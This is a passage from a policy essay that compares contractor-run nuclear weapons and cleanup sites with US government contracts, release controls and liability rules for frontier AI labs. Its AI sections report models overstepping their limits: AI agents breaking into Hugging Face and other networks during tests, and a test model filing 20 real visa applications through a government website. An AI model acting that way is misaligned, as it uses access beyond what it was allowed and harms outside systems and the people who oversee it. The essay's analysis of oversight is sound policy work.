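The usual explanation is that Kaiser-Hill's job had a clear end and anyone could see whether a building was still standing, whereas a weapons laboratory has to balance production, research and safety indefinitely. That surely made the cleanup contract easier to write, but the drum that burst was also part of a job with an end. After a wildfire came close to the waste at Los Alamos, the laboratory had agreed with New Mexico to remove 3,706 cubic meters of it by June 30, 2014. A deadline measured in cubic meters requires a contractor to move drums but does not cover what is inside them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts trouble in this situation, because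 the volume is easy to measure and the chemistry is not.

The cleanup also had unusual advantages unrelated to the fee. Congress supplied steady funding every year. The DOE took responsibility for providing shipping containers and finding places to send the waste, and other sites gave Rocky Flats priority. Plutonium barely dissolves in water, so it had stayed mostly in the soil and had not reached the groundwater. Incentive fees have a poor record elsewhere. GAO examined 27 such contracts at the Defense Department and found that about half had missed their target price or were going to.

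Having outside regulators probably matters more, but it also matters what they could see. New Mexico regulated the waste at Los Alamos but discovered the bad mixture only after the drum had burst. At Rocky Flats, state and federal officials watched the digging, saw soil samples from each area, and could demand more work before the contractor collected its final fee. They were enforcing the same kind of waste laws that the DOE had spent much of the 1980s trying to keep out of the plant.

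## Britain's contractor-run nuclear sites and their return to state control

Outside oversight had helped the Rocky Flats cleanup, and Britain's two most important contractor-run sites, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) and Sellafield, had it too, through an independent regulator that licensed the operators. The government still ended both contracts early and took back the operating companies, citing money and control more than accidents.

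### The weapons sites

AWE makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. In 1993 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) contracted the consortium Hunting-BRAE to run it (Wallace, 2020). In 1999, after a competition, the MOD awarded a 25-year contract to another consortium, AWE Management Ltd. By 2020 Lockheed Martin held 51 percent of AWE Management, alongside Jacobs Engineering and Serco, according to Civil Service World's *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology* (2020). That year the defence secretary, Wallace (2020), told Parliament that the state would take back the running of AWE.

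The MOD kept the land and buildings. The consortium ran the sites through a separate company, AWE plc, which held the nuclear licenses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces those licenses and, unlike the American safety board, can stop construction or prosecute the operator.

ONR used its powers often. It put Aldermaston under closer supervision in 2013, and by 2016 Burghfield was under closer supervision too. Newbury Today's *AWE Aldermaston placed in regulatory measures for fourth year in a row* attributes this to shortages of skilled staff, aging plant and delays in building new facilities. AWE also missed a February 2014 deadline to compact and encapsulate 1,000 drums of radioactive waste. ONR served a formal notice in July 2015, and AWE satisfied it in October 2016, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.K. Nuclear Deterrent Contractor Moves to Improve Waste Management* (2016).

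ONR later issued two more pairs of notices covering both sites. The first pair concerned poor control over changes to safety documents (*Regulator requires improvements at Atomic Weapons Establishment*, 2017). The second concerned reorganizations that AWE had not properly checked for their effect on safety (*Regulator requires improvements at AWE*, 2019). ONR saw no immediate danger in the 2019 failings, but it issued the notices after already trying an enforcement letter, targeted inspections and advice. It also prosecuted AWE after an electrician suffered burns in 2017, and a court fined the company £1 million, according to the BBC's *AWE Aldermaston*.

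Inspectors who answered to neither the contractor nor the MOD found the failings at AWE and published them, although AWE was slow to fix them. This was an improvement on Rocky Flats, where the DOE had learned most of what it knew from Rockwell.

### A late and expensive warhead factory

The worst problems were with MENSA, a new plant at Burghfield for assembling and dismantling warheads. The MOD began the project in 2011 at an expected cost of £734 million. By late 2019 the forecast was £1.8 billion, and the plant was more than six years late. These figures come from *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament much as GAO does for Congress.

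The MOD paid for the whole overrun because the contract did not require AWE to share it. When the MOD postponed some of the work on MENSA to meet its annual budget, the postponed spending counted as a saving under the contract, and AWE earned a reward for it. The MOD also kept paying AWE's management fees during the delay. These payments were part of a £97 million increase in cost, according to *Defence Nuclear Infrastructure* (2020), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

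Still, the MOD's haste raised costs more than AWE's fees did. The NAO examined MENSA together with two nuclear submarine projects that had also overrun. Of the combined £1.35 billion increase, £647 million came from starting to build before the requirements or designs were ready. Extra contractor fees accounted for £114 million, and contractors' failures to deliver on time or to standard for £87 million, according to Janes. Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems operated the sites of the two submarine projects, so the problem was not limited to AWE's contract.

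Some of the money went on unnecessary safety features. The Public Accounts Committee heard that all sides accepted there had been some "gold-plating", such as over-engineered blast doors at MENSA. ONR was responsible for safety, and AWE did not pay for the doors. The MOD paid for them but had no formal role in agreeing the design with ONR. Defenders of contractors would expect a firm on cost-plus terms to over-engineer. But the delay was also bad for safety, because AWE had to keep using the old plant. The MOD expected to spend £21 million on upgrades to keep ONR's approval for it.

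### Why the ministry took AWE back

Wallace announced in November 2020 that AWE plc would become a public body wholly owned by the MOD, and the change took effect on July 1, 2021. The MOD used a clause that let it end the contract without alleging any fault. The ministry's most senior official, Lovegrove (2020), explained the decision in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee that did not mention the enforcement notices. He credited the consortium with bringing stability, but expected state ownership to make the warhead program more agile, simplify the relationship with AWE and give the MOD more direct control of the risks.

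Lovegrove also wrote that the old contract had transferred risk to industry and that ending it would return that risk to the MOD. This is hard to reconcile with the audit. The MOD had paid for every overrun on MENSA, and it had told the committee that year that nuclear risks are generally too large for private companies to carry. The committee had asked the MOD to stop writing contracts in which the transfer of risk was "illusory". If the consortium was carrying little of the risk, ending the contract did not expose the MOD to much more of it.

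### Hired owners at Sellafield

Sellafield, on the coast of northwest England, is Britain's largest and most hazardous nuclear site. It reprocessed spent fuel and holds radioactive waste from past decades in deteriorating ponds and silos. By 2008 its main task was cleanup. The site was not competing with a rival, but delay was still dangerous because it left the waste in old buildings for longer.

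The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body, owns the Sellafield site. In November 2008 it made a consortium called Nuclear Management Partners the owner of Sellafield Ltd, the company that held the site license. The American engineering firm URS led the consortium, which also included AMEC of Britain and AREVA of France. According to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the Sellafield site* (2015), the NDA reimbursed Sellafield Ltd's spending and paid it a basic fee and a performance fee, and the company could pass both fees to the consortium as dividends.

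The consortium's ownership of Sellafield Ltd was unusually weak. Under the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's (NDA) *Parent Body Agreement* (2008), it needed the NDA's consent to appoint directors, change the company's business or dispose of the company's assets, and it had to hand back the shares when the contract ended. The NDA wanted the consortium to provide experienced managers.

### The indemnity and Parliament

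British law already protected the operator of a nuclear site. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 makes the operator liable without proof of fault, but the cap on that liability was £140 million in 2008. The bidders worried that courts abroad could award unlimited damages, especially in the United States, which had not joined the treaties behind the British law. No insurer would cover that risk. A minister told Parliament that no bidder could proceed without an indemnity, because the possible liabilities would far exceed the fees. DuPont and General Electric had also insisted on indemnities in the 1940s.

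The indemnity covered claims outside the 1965 Act and the consortium's legal costs, and lasted for 30 years after the contract ended. It was stricter than the American version in one respect, because the consortium had to bear its losses each year up to a threshold, which rose if someone working for it had caused the accident deliberately or with "reckless disregard" for the consequences. The NDA removed the amounts from the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much the consortium stood to lose.

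American contractors successfully opposed distinctions between degrees of fault in the 1980s, but an American-led consortium signed a British contract that relied on one. It may have accepted the term because the threshold was low, or because the 1965 Act had already removed most of the risk. Even so, the contract shows that a government can leave a contractor with part of the cost of its own recklessness and still find a bidder.

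Members of Parliament objected mainly to how the government approved the indemnity. When it gave a similar indemnity for a waste site at Drigg in February 2008, it published a statement and allowed 14 sitting days for objections. For Sellafield, it wrote privately to the chairs of two committees on July 14. The copy it had promised to put in the parliamentary library arrived in mid-October, more than 75 days after the period for objections had ended. In *Parliamentary Oversight Of Sellafield Indemnification*, a motion that 39 members signed, Flynn (2008) complained that the effect was "to privatise the profits" and leave the liabilities with taxpayers. In a second motion, *Sellafield Indemnification And Parliamentary Oversight*, Davies (2008) added that the consortium was exempt from freedom of information law.

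The Acronym Institute's *Nuclear Industry Finance* (2008) reproduces the debate that followed in November. The minister, Mike O'Brien, blamed a junior official's mistake and said that letters to a committee chair were not secret. He also pointed out, correctly, that the public had always owned the site and its liabilities, but the promise to the consortium was new, and most members had no chance to question it in time. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who had not objected in July, asked the government in October to reopen the period for objections, but the handover went ahead on November 24.

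The government has since used private notification again. In May 2026 it disclosed an indemnity for moving nuclear material from Venezuela to the United States, after telling two committee chairs in confidence, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and Nuclear Transport Solutions Project* (2026). That job had obvious security reasons for discretion, but the Sellafield contract was a commercial competition, which shows that a government can keep an indemnity out of public view even outside a weapons program.

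### The consortium's record

The NDA's estimate of the cost of cleaning up Sellafield rose from £25 billion in March 2010 to £48 billion in March 2014 and £53 billion in February 2015. Most of the increase was in forecasts of future work, not money already spent, and the NDA attributed it mainly to a better understanding of what was in the buildings. Sellafield Ltd fell somewhat short of its plans between 2011 and 2014, completing about 91 percent of scheduled work and getting about 95 pence of planned work for each pound it spent.

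The forecasts for emptying the four most dangerous stores are just as hard to interpret. The NAO compiled them from successive plans, and the first plan predates the consortium.

| Store | 2007 plan | 2010 plan | 2011 plan | 2014 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation Magnox storage pond | 2015 | 2043 | 2034 | 2033 |
| Pile fuel storage pond | 2021 | 2042 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Pile fuel cladding silo | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | 2033 |
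| Magnox swarf storage silo | 2029 | 2045 | 2036 | 2050 |

The National Audit Office emphasized that the two silos had slipped by 10 and 14 years since 2011. Compared with the 2010 plan, the silos were only seven and five years late, and the two ponds were due 10 and 18 years early. A performance fee is hard to design when the baseline moves this much. Rocky Flats had a closing date a few years away, but the NDA did not expect to clear Sellafield until 2120.

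In October 2013 the NDA extended the consortium's contract for another five years. The Public Accounts Committee protested in *Sellafield contract extended despite spiralling costs and poor performance* (2014). The NDA had little room to refuse because the 2008 agreement required an extension if Sellafield Ltd met certain minimum standards. It could still have ended the contract at will, but later said that it first needed to be sure it had a better alternative. In January 2015, after a review, the NDA announced that it would end the contract. The cancellation cost only £430,000, according to The Guardian's *Sellafield cleanup costs rise by £5bn in year, says watchdog* (2015).

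### The same companies under state ownership

Sellafield Ltd became a subsidiary of the NDA in April 2016. The NDA also took back a group of older nuclear sites in 2019, after a court found that it had mishandled the competition to run them. At both Sellafield and AWE, the operating company kept its license and its unfinished projects when the shareholder changed. This made it easier to remove the contractor and allows a rough comparison of private and state owners.

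In 2018 the National Audit Office (NAO) found that progress in reducing risk at Sellafield had "taken an encouraging turn for the better", as World Nuclear News' *UK audit office sees progress at Sellafield* reported. The NAO's next audit, *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024), was much harsher. It put the total cost at £136 billion and the end date at 2125. That cost is not comparable with the 2015 figure of £53 billion, which discounted future spending. The dates for largely emptying three of the ponds and silos had slipped by 6 to 13 years since 2018, according to the Times and Star. Four big projects had become £1.15 billion more expensive over the same period. By the standard that Parliament applied to the consortium, the state has done no better with the oldest buildings.

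Problems with performance pay also continued under state ownership. In 2023 Sellafield Ltd overpaid its staff £2.1 million in bonuses because senior managers counted one missed target as met and left another out of the assessment, as TheBusinessDesk reported in *Sellafield nuclear site ‘not yet achieving value for money’ claims new report*. The overpayment was only about £200 a person, but it resulted from much the same practice the grand jury had accused Rockwell of, assessing its own performance.

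The Public Accounts Committee's 2025 report was also critical, finding that Sellafield Ltd had missed most of its annual targets for retrieving waste from several buildings. These include the swarf silo, which has leaked radioactive water into the ground since 2018. The NDA maintains that the soil contains the radioactivity and the public is not at risk, according to the IET's *Sellafield’s intolerable risks threaten to push decommissioning bill past £136bn*. Morby's *MPs back Sellafield delivery shake-up but costs spiralling to £136bn* reports that the committee also found four of the five major projects approved since 2018 to be on schedule and within budget. Sellafield Ltd was using long-term contracts with private partners for such projects, so the best results under state ownership still involved contractors.

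The clearest gain is in fees. The NDA saves about £140 million a year by no longer paying companies to manage its sites, according to the National Audit Office's *Sellafield nuclear site not yet achieving value for money*. It saves another £30 million on insurance because, with the change of owner, the government now indemnifies the NDA itself instead of a private body.

AWE's safety record has improved under state ownership, but it has still had lapses. In August 2024 workers damaged an explosive component at Aldermaston by failing to follow procedures. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) served an improvement notice that October and closed it in August 2025, according to *AWE complies with improvement notice* (2025). ONR was still seeking better safety leadership and culture at AWE when its inspectors visited the explosives unit in February 2026, according to its *Atomic Weapons Establishment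 Aldermaston* (2026).

But in March 2025 ONR returned Aldermaston to routine supervision, citing "significant and sustained safety improvements" (*Nuclear site returns to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements*, 2025). The MOD had taken over nearly four years earlier, and ONR had stepped up its supervision twelve years earlier, so either change might explain the improvements.

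## Frontier AI labs and the US government: contracts, controls and liability in 2025 and 2026

The British state owned the AWE and Sellafield sites throughout, so it could remove the companies in charge and keep the work going. The US government has no such power over the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The labs built their models with private money and sell them to businesses and the public. In 2025 and 2026 the government bought access to the models and began to influence when the labs could release them. It did not take ownership of the models, and there is no public sign that it agreed to pay for any harm they might cause.

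| | Nuclear weapons site | Frontier lab under a Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owns the site, the equipment and the product | The lab owns the model, and the lab or a cloud company usually owns the computers |
| Operation | The contractor runs the site for the government alone | The lab trains the model for all its customers and helps the military use it |
| Payment | Costs plus a fee | Fixed sums up to a ceiling, or ordinary prices |
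| Liability | The government pays for nuclear accidents | Ordinary law applies, with no known indemnity |

The Department of Energy comes closer to the old model. In November 2025 President Trump ordered it to begin the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories into one AI platform for scientific research. The government owns those laboratories, and contractors run sixteen of the seventeen. But the contractors are mostly universities, nonprofits and engineering firms. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI joined the project as outside collaborators, so they supply the laboratories but don't run any of them.

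### What the Pentagon bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The terms stayed largely hidden until the news site The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of heavily redacted records. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the four companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the military's classified networks. All four contracts provide for the lab and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

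The labs also agreed to help the Pentagon foresee the dangers of future models, including their own. The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes the contracts' term for this work, "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

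The DOE learned most of what it knew about Rocky Flats from Rockwell, which supports her argument. But the labs know things about their next models that no outsider could, as DuPont did about its reactors in 1943. The Pentagon has good reason to ask them for forecasts, but it also needs people who can tell when a forecast is wrong, as the later trouble at Savannah River suggests.

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. A version of OpenAI's contract in the records called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", and this clause led to a public argument. OpenAI told Biddle (2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*) that this version was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract did not include it. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the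 confirmation hours later.

OpenAI may well be right about what it signed, but even a draft shows what the Pentagon wanted. The clause has a familiar weakness, because refusals are easy to count but it takes judgment to tell whether a particular one was a nuisance or prevented a disaster. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that a contractor under pressure over the number of refusals will neglect whether each one was justified.

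### Fixed sums and small bills

The Pentagon's 2025 contract with OpenAI is for a fixed amount rather than on cost-plus terms. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists it as an "other transaction agreement", a type of deal that avoids most procurement rules. The contract is also exempt from the cost accounting standards that many defense contractors must follow when they charge their costs to the government. The Pentagon had committed about $2 million under it, one percent of the contract's ceiling.

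This is a fixed-price contract, which in Laffont and Tirole's model gives the lab a reason to skimp on any quality the Pentagon cannot verify, possibly including safety testing. At these prices, however, the contract can hardly affect how carefully OpenAI builds a model it also sells to everyone else.

Other federal payments have been small too. *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* (Poulson) describes a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each (GSA 2025). DuPont accepted a $1 fee because it wanted no profit from the atomic bomb, whereas OpenAI presumably hopes that agencies will pay more once they depend on ChatGPT.

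The Pentagon also has more sellers to choose from than Groves did. By May 2026 it had contracts for classified work with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI, according to *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (Financial Radars, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), but Anthropic was on neither list.

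### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24 he told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept that term within three days. The Pentagon also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defense orders first. Anthropic refused to accept the term on February 26.

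OpenAI announced its own agreement the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", a set of layered safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The published terms mostly tie the military to existing law on surveillance and policing. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that company engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models and that cleared safety researchers will be involved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the models may run only on cloud networks and that intelligence agencies cannot use them without a change to the contract. OpenAI was relying partly on its own people and software to prevent misuse, whereas Anthropic had insisted on prohibitions. This gives OpenAI an operating role somewhat like a weapons contractor's, except that OpenAI still owns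 the product.

On March 3 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and his department then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The court opinion that later upheld the decision, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), gives the most detailed public account of the reasons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, had written a memorandum citing Anthropic's refusal and its ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

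Hegseth had relied on two laws, and two courts ruled differently. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Lin also halted two broader measures, Trump's ban on Anthropic across the federal government and Hegseth's rule that military contractors could not deal with the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

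On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on models that are never updated. It accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but held that only the company's conduct matters under the law.

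Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate sabotage, not a company openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

This dispute could hardly have arisen at Hanford, where the government owned the plutonium as soon as the plant produced it and DuPont had no say in what the Army did with it. Anthropic kept ownership of its model and could attach conditions to its use. The majority treated that continuing control as a security risk, whatever the owner intended. The same reasoning would apply to any privately owned model that the military depends on, so it could be used to argue for public ownership.

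Anthropic's ownership of Claude also made the company harder to replace. The government owned the Savannah River plant, so when DuPont left, Westinghouse took over the plant and nearly all the staff. The Pentagon could not keep Claude and hire another company to run it. Its 180-day period ended at the start of September, and on September 11 it was still moving classified work to other models and was set to finish by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

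DuPont, General Electric and Rockwell could all stop working for the government. Anthropic tried to continue on its own terms, and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. A lab with large private sales could therefore lose more in a dispute with the government than its federal contracts are worth. Anthropic's dispute was over restrictions on how the military could use its model. A lab that objected to an unsafe schedule might face the same threat, and it would know what had happened to Anthropic.

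### Control over new models

The government has also begun to act on models it is not buying. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give federal agencies access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Sharing is voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

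Trump had postponed a stricter version two weeks earlier, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access and that industry had complained of overregulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, told senators that the only change was a shorter deadline for setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said the draft he had seen was stronger and called the final order "watered-down". He later proposed a bill under which the National Security Agency would review models before release, with penalties for companies that did not cooperate.

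Formally, then, the labs decided what the government saw. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the labs were setting the pace of both the technology and the policy debate. That was a fair description in early June, but less so after June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

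If the White House's framework for advanced models is a kind of license, it is a strange one. The White House says it finished the framework on time, but it has not disclosed the contents or who reviewed them. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, publishes the conditions a site must meet and the notices it serves when an operator breaks them. Even the companies that saw the White House framework are largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release.

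That gap mattered because such an incident had just happened. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the weapons sites, secrecy kept neighbors for decades from learning about releases. A private lab can be just as reluctant to publish bad news, and if its framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the lab has broken a rule.

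### The Accord and the auditors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that oversees the work.

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had used a real government form on the State Department's website when the practice copy it was trying to fill in would not load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It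 also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The language was strong, but no reporting process existed yet. The task force asked Emil Michael to design one. The government's technical and security agencies then published voluntary advice for companies on preparing for incidents.

The Accord set no dates for its four commitments, but the White House announced some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists two deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The controls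 should ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

An outside auditor could improve on the DOE's arrangement with Rockwell, which appears to have drafted its own grades. But each lab will choose and pay its auditor, and audits have no deadline for completion. The companies also set the minimum standards themselves, as Kaiser-Hill did with its first targets at Rocky Flats. The December dates do not give an AI auditor the power that regulators had at Rocky Flats to demand more work before the contractor collected its final fee.

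### Who would pay for a disaster

The Pentagon could indemnify a lab under Public Law 85-804, but no public evidence shows that it has. It redacted much of the contract paperwork, so an undisclosed indemnity could exist. As far as is publicly known, a lab that causes harm faces ordinary lawsuits. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Rockwell and Dow passed their legal bills for Rocky Flats to the government, but OpenAI has no known arrangement to do so.

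Some proposed laws would reduce the labs' liability. The best known is Illinois bill SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) explains that the bill would protect a developer from lawsuits over "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

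OpenAI argued that this approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. It also said it would prefer one federal framework to a patchwork of state rules. The bill would lapse if Congress passed overlapping rules. The reporting condition has some value, since a company that wanted protection would have to tell the public something about its precautions, but the bill would also remove a reason to take them.

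The hypothetical plant described earlier, for example, faced a possible $5 billion accident and could avert $50 million of expected harm by pausing, which would cost $15 million. A court applying an ordinary negligence rule would probably hold the owner liable for carrying on, so the owner would pause. Under the Illinois rule, an AI developer in the same position would owe nothing unless a court found that carrying on was reckless, which is much harder to prove than negligence. Read literally, the bill would also let injured people sue a careless developer if there were 99 of them, but not if there were 100.

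Like SB 3444, Price-Anderson protects careless contractors, but it also gives victims a fund to claim from. Under SB 3444, victims of a catastrophe could have to bear their own losses if the developer was negligent but not reckless. OpenAI supported the bill, which depends on courts to separate degrees of negligence. Nuclear contractors told Congress in the 1980s that courts could not do this reliably.

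The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in Congress in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using AI, but only if the developers publish certain information about their models. It would not protect reckless developers. Like the Illinois bill, it would limit what victims can claim and would not make the government pay.

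The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead increase the pressure on companies. It would require them to be able to shut down their models and to report any use of that ability within 15 days. The homeland security secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Even the smaller figure is twenty times the daily fine that Congress set for DOE contractors in 1988, without adjusting for inflation. Fines that large could make a lab more cautious before any accident happened, but as at the weapons sites, their effect would depend largely on whether officials were willing to impose them.

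Liability also affects what companies tell the government, because a lawyer who expects a disclosure to become evidence in a lawsuit will advise the company to say less. A 2015 law protected firms that shared information about software vulnerabilities, but Faegre Drinker warned in early September that the protection would expire at the end of that month unless Congress acted. The June order depends on companies volunteering that kind of information.

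### Customer and gatekeeper

The government is mainly a customer of the frontier labs, and a small one judging by the sums on public record. It is also becoming a gatekeeper for model releases. Its formal powers over releases are modest, but the export-control action and the treatment of Anthropic give companies good reason to cooperate with requests they could legally refuse. The government does not own the models, and owning the national laboratories gives it no control over the companies that train those models.

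Several of the pressures that critics blame for the failures at the weapons sites are present at the AI labs even though the government doesn't own them. Officials worry about losing a race, the rules for releases are secret, and the labs could earn far more from private customers than from any award fee. The main thing missing is the indemnity, so a lab can still lose its own money in court, at least up to the value of its assets.

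In the early weapons program, the AEC both wanted the plutonium and judged whether the plants were safe. A similar overlap of roles has already returned with AI. Emil Michael wrote the memorandum that helped exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's systems, and his office answered The Intercept's questions about OpenAI's contract. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and is designing the process through which both companies will report their accidents.

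## Would the contractor model fit a national AI program?

The government can already influence when a lab releases a model, but it owns none of the models. Several people have proposed a national program in which the state would own or direct the most advanced AI work and the labs would carry it out.

### The proposals

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project devoted to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. That wording makes speed part of the program's purpose before anyone has written a contract.

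Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, is more cautious. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, he thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project "breaks down rather quickly" because private companies are the main players in AI and made most of the investments. He would still keep the DOE's model, in which companies and universities run laboratories under federal supervision. He notes that the department has guarded nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years, owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and knows how to supply large amounts of electricity. It can also help competing companies without leaking one company's secrets to another, as its Idaho laboratory does for rival designers of nuclear reactors.

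The Idaho example supports a narrower arrangement than the one at Hanford, because the reactor companies use the laboratory but don't run it. Poneman also mentions that some 14,000 federal officials supervise more than 95,000 contractor staff, "at least theoretically!" Much of what went wrong at Rocky Flats and Savannah River involved weak federal supervision of contractors. His essay does not discuss fees or indemnities.

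Harris and Harris (2025) come closest to proposing a GOCO program in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, which studies AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the government might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. They concluded that the DOE would probably have to own the project. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run it day to day. The government would instead supervise at a high level and closely monitor only security, control of the models and the chain of command.

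Their funding plan differs from the nuclear precedent. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models and would earn returns from any the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the models, which investors have little reason to fund. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that isn't supports this division. This division would also leave investors, who pay for most of the project, with a direct interest in releasing models sooner.

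*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) favors a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allied governments. Belfield expects this to be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a purely national project, and safer than leaving the work to the largest technology companies.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project less dangerous if one is created, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize the work. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. Developers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before training it, before using it internally, and each time they gave it new permissions. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run,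 the long computation that produces a model, but keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people.

She takes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for appointing the members, but not for their powers, since that board can only make recommendations.

### The state as insurer of last resort

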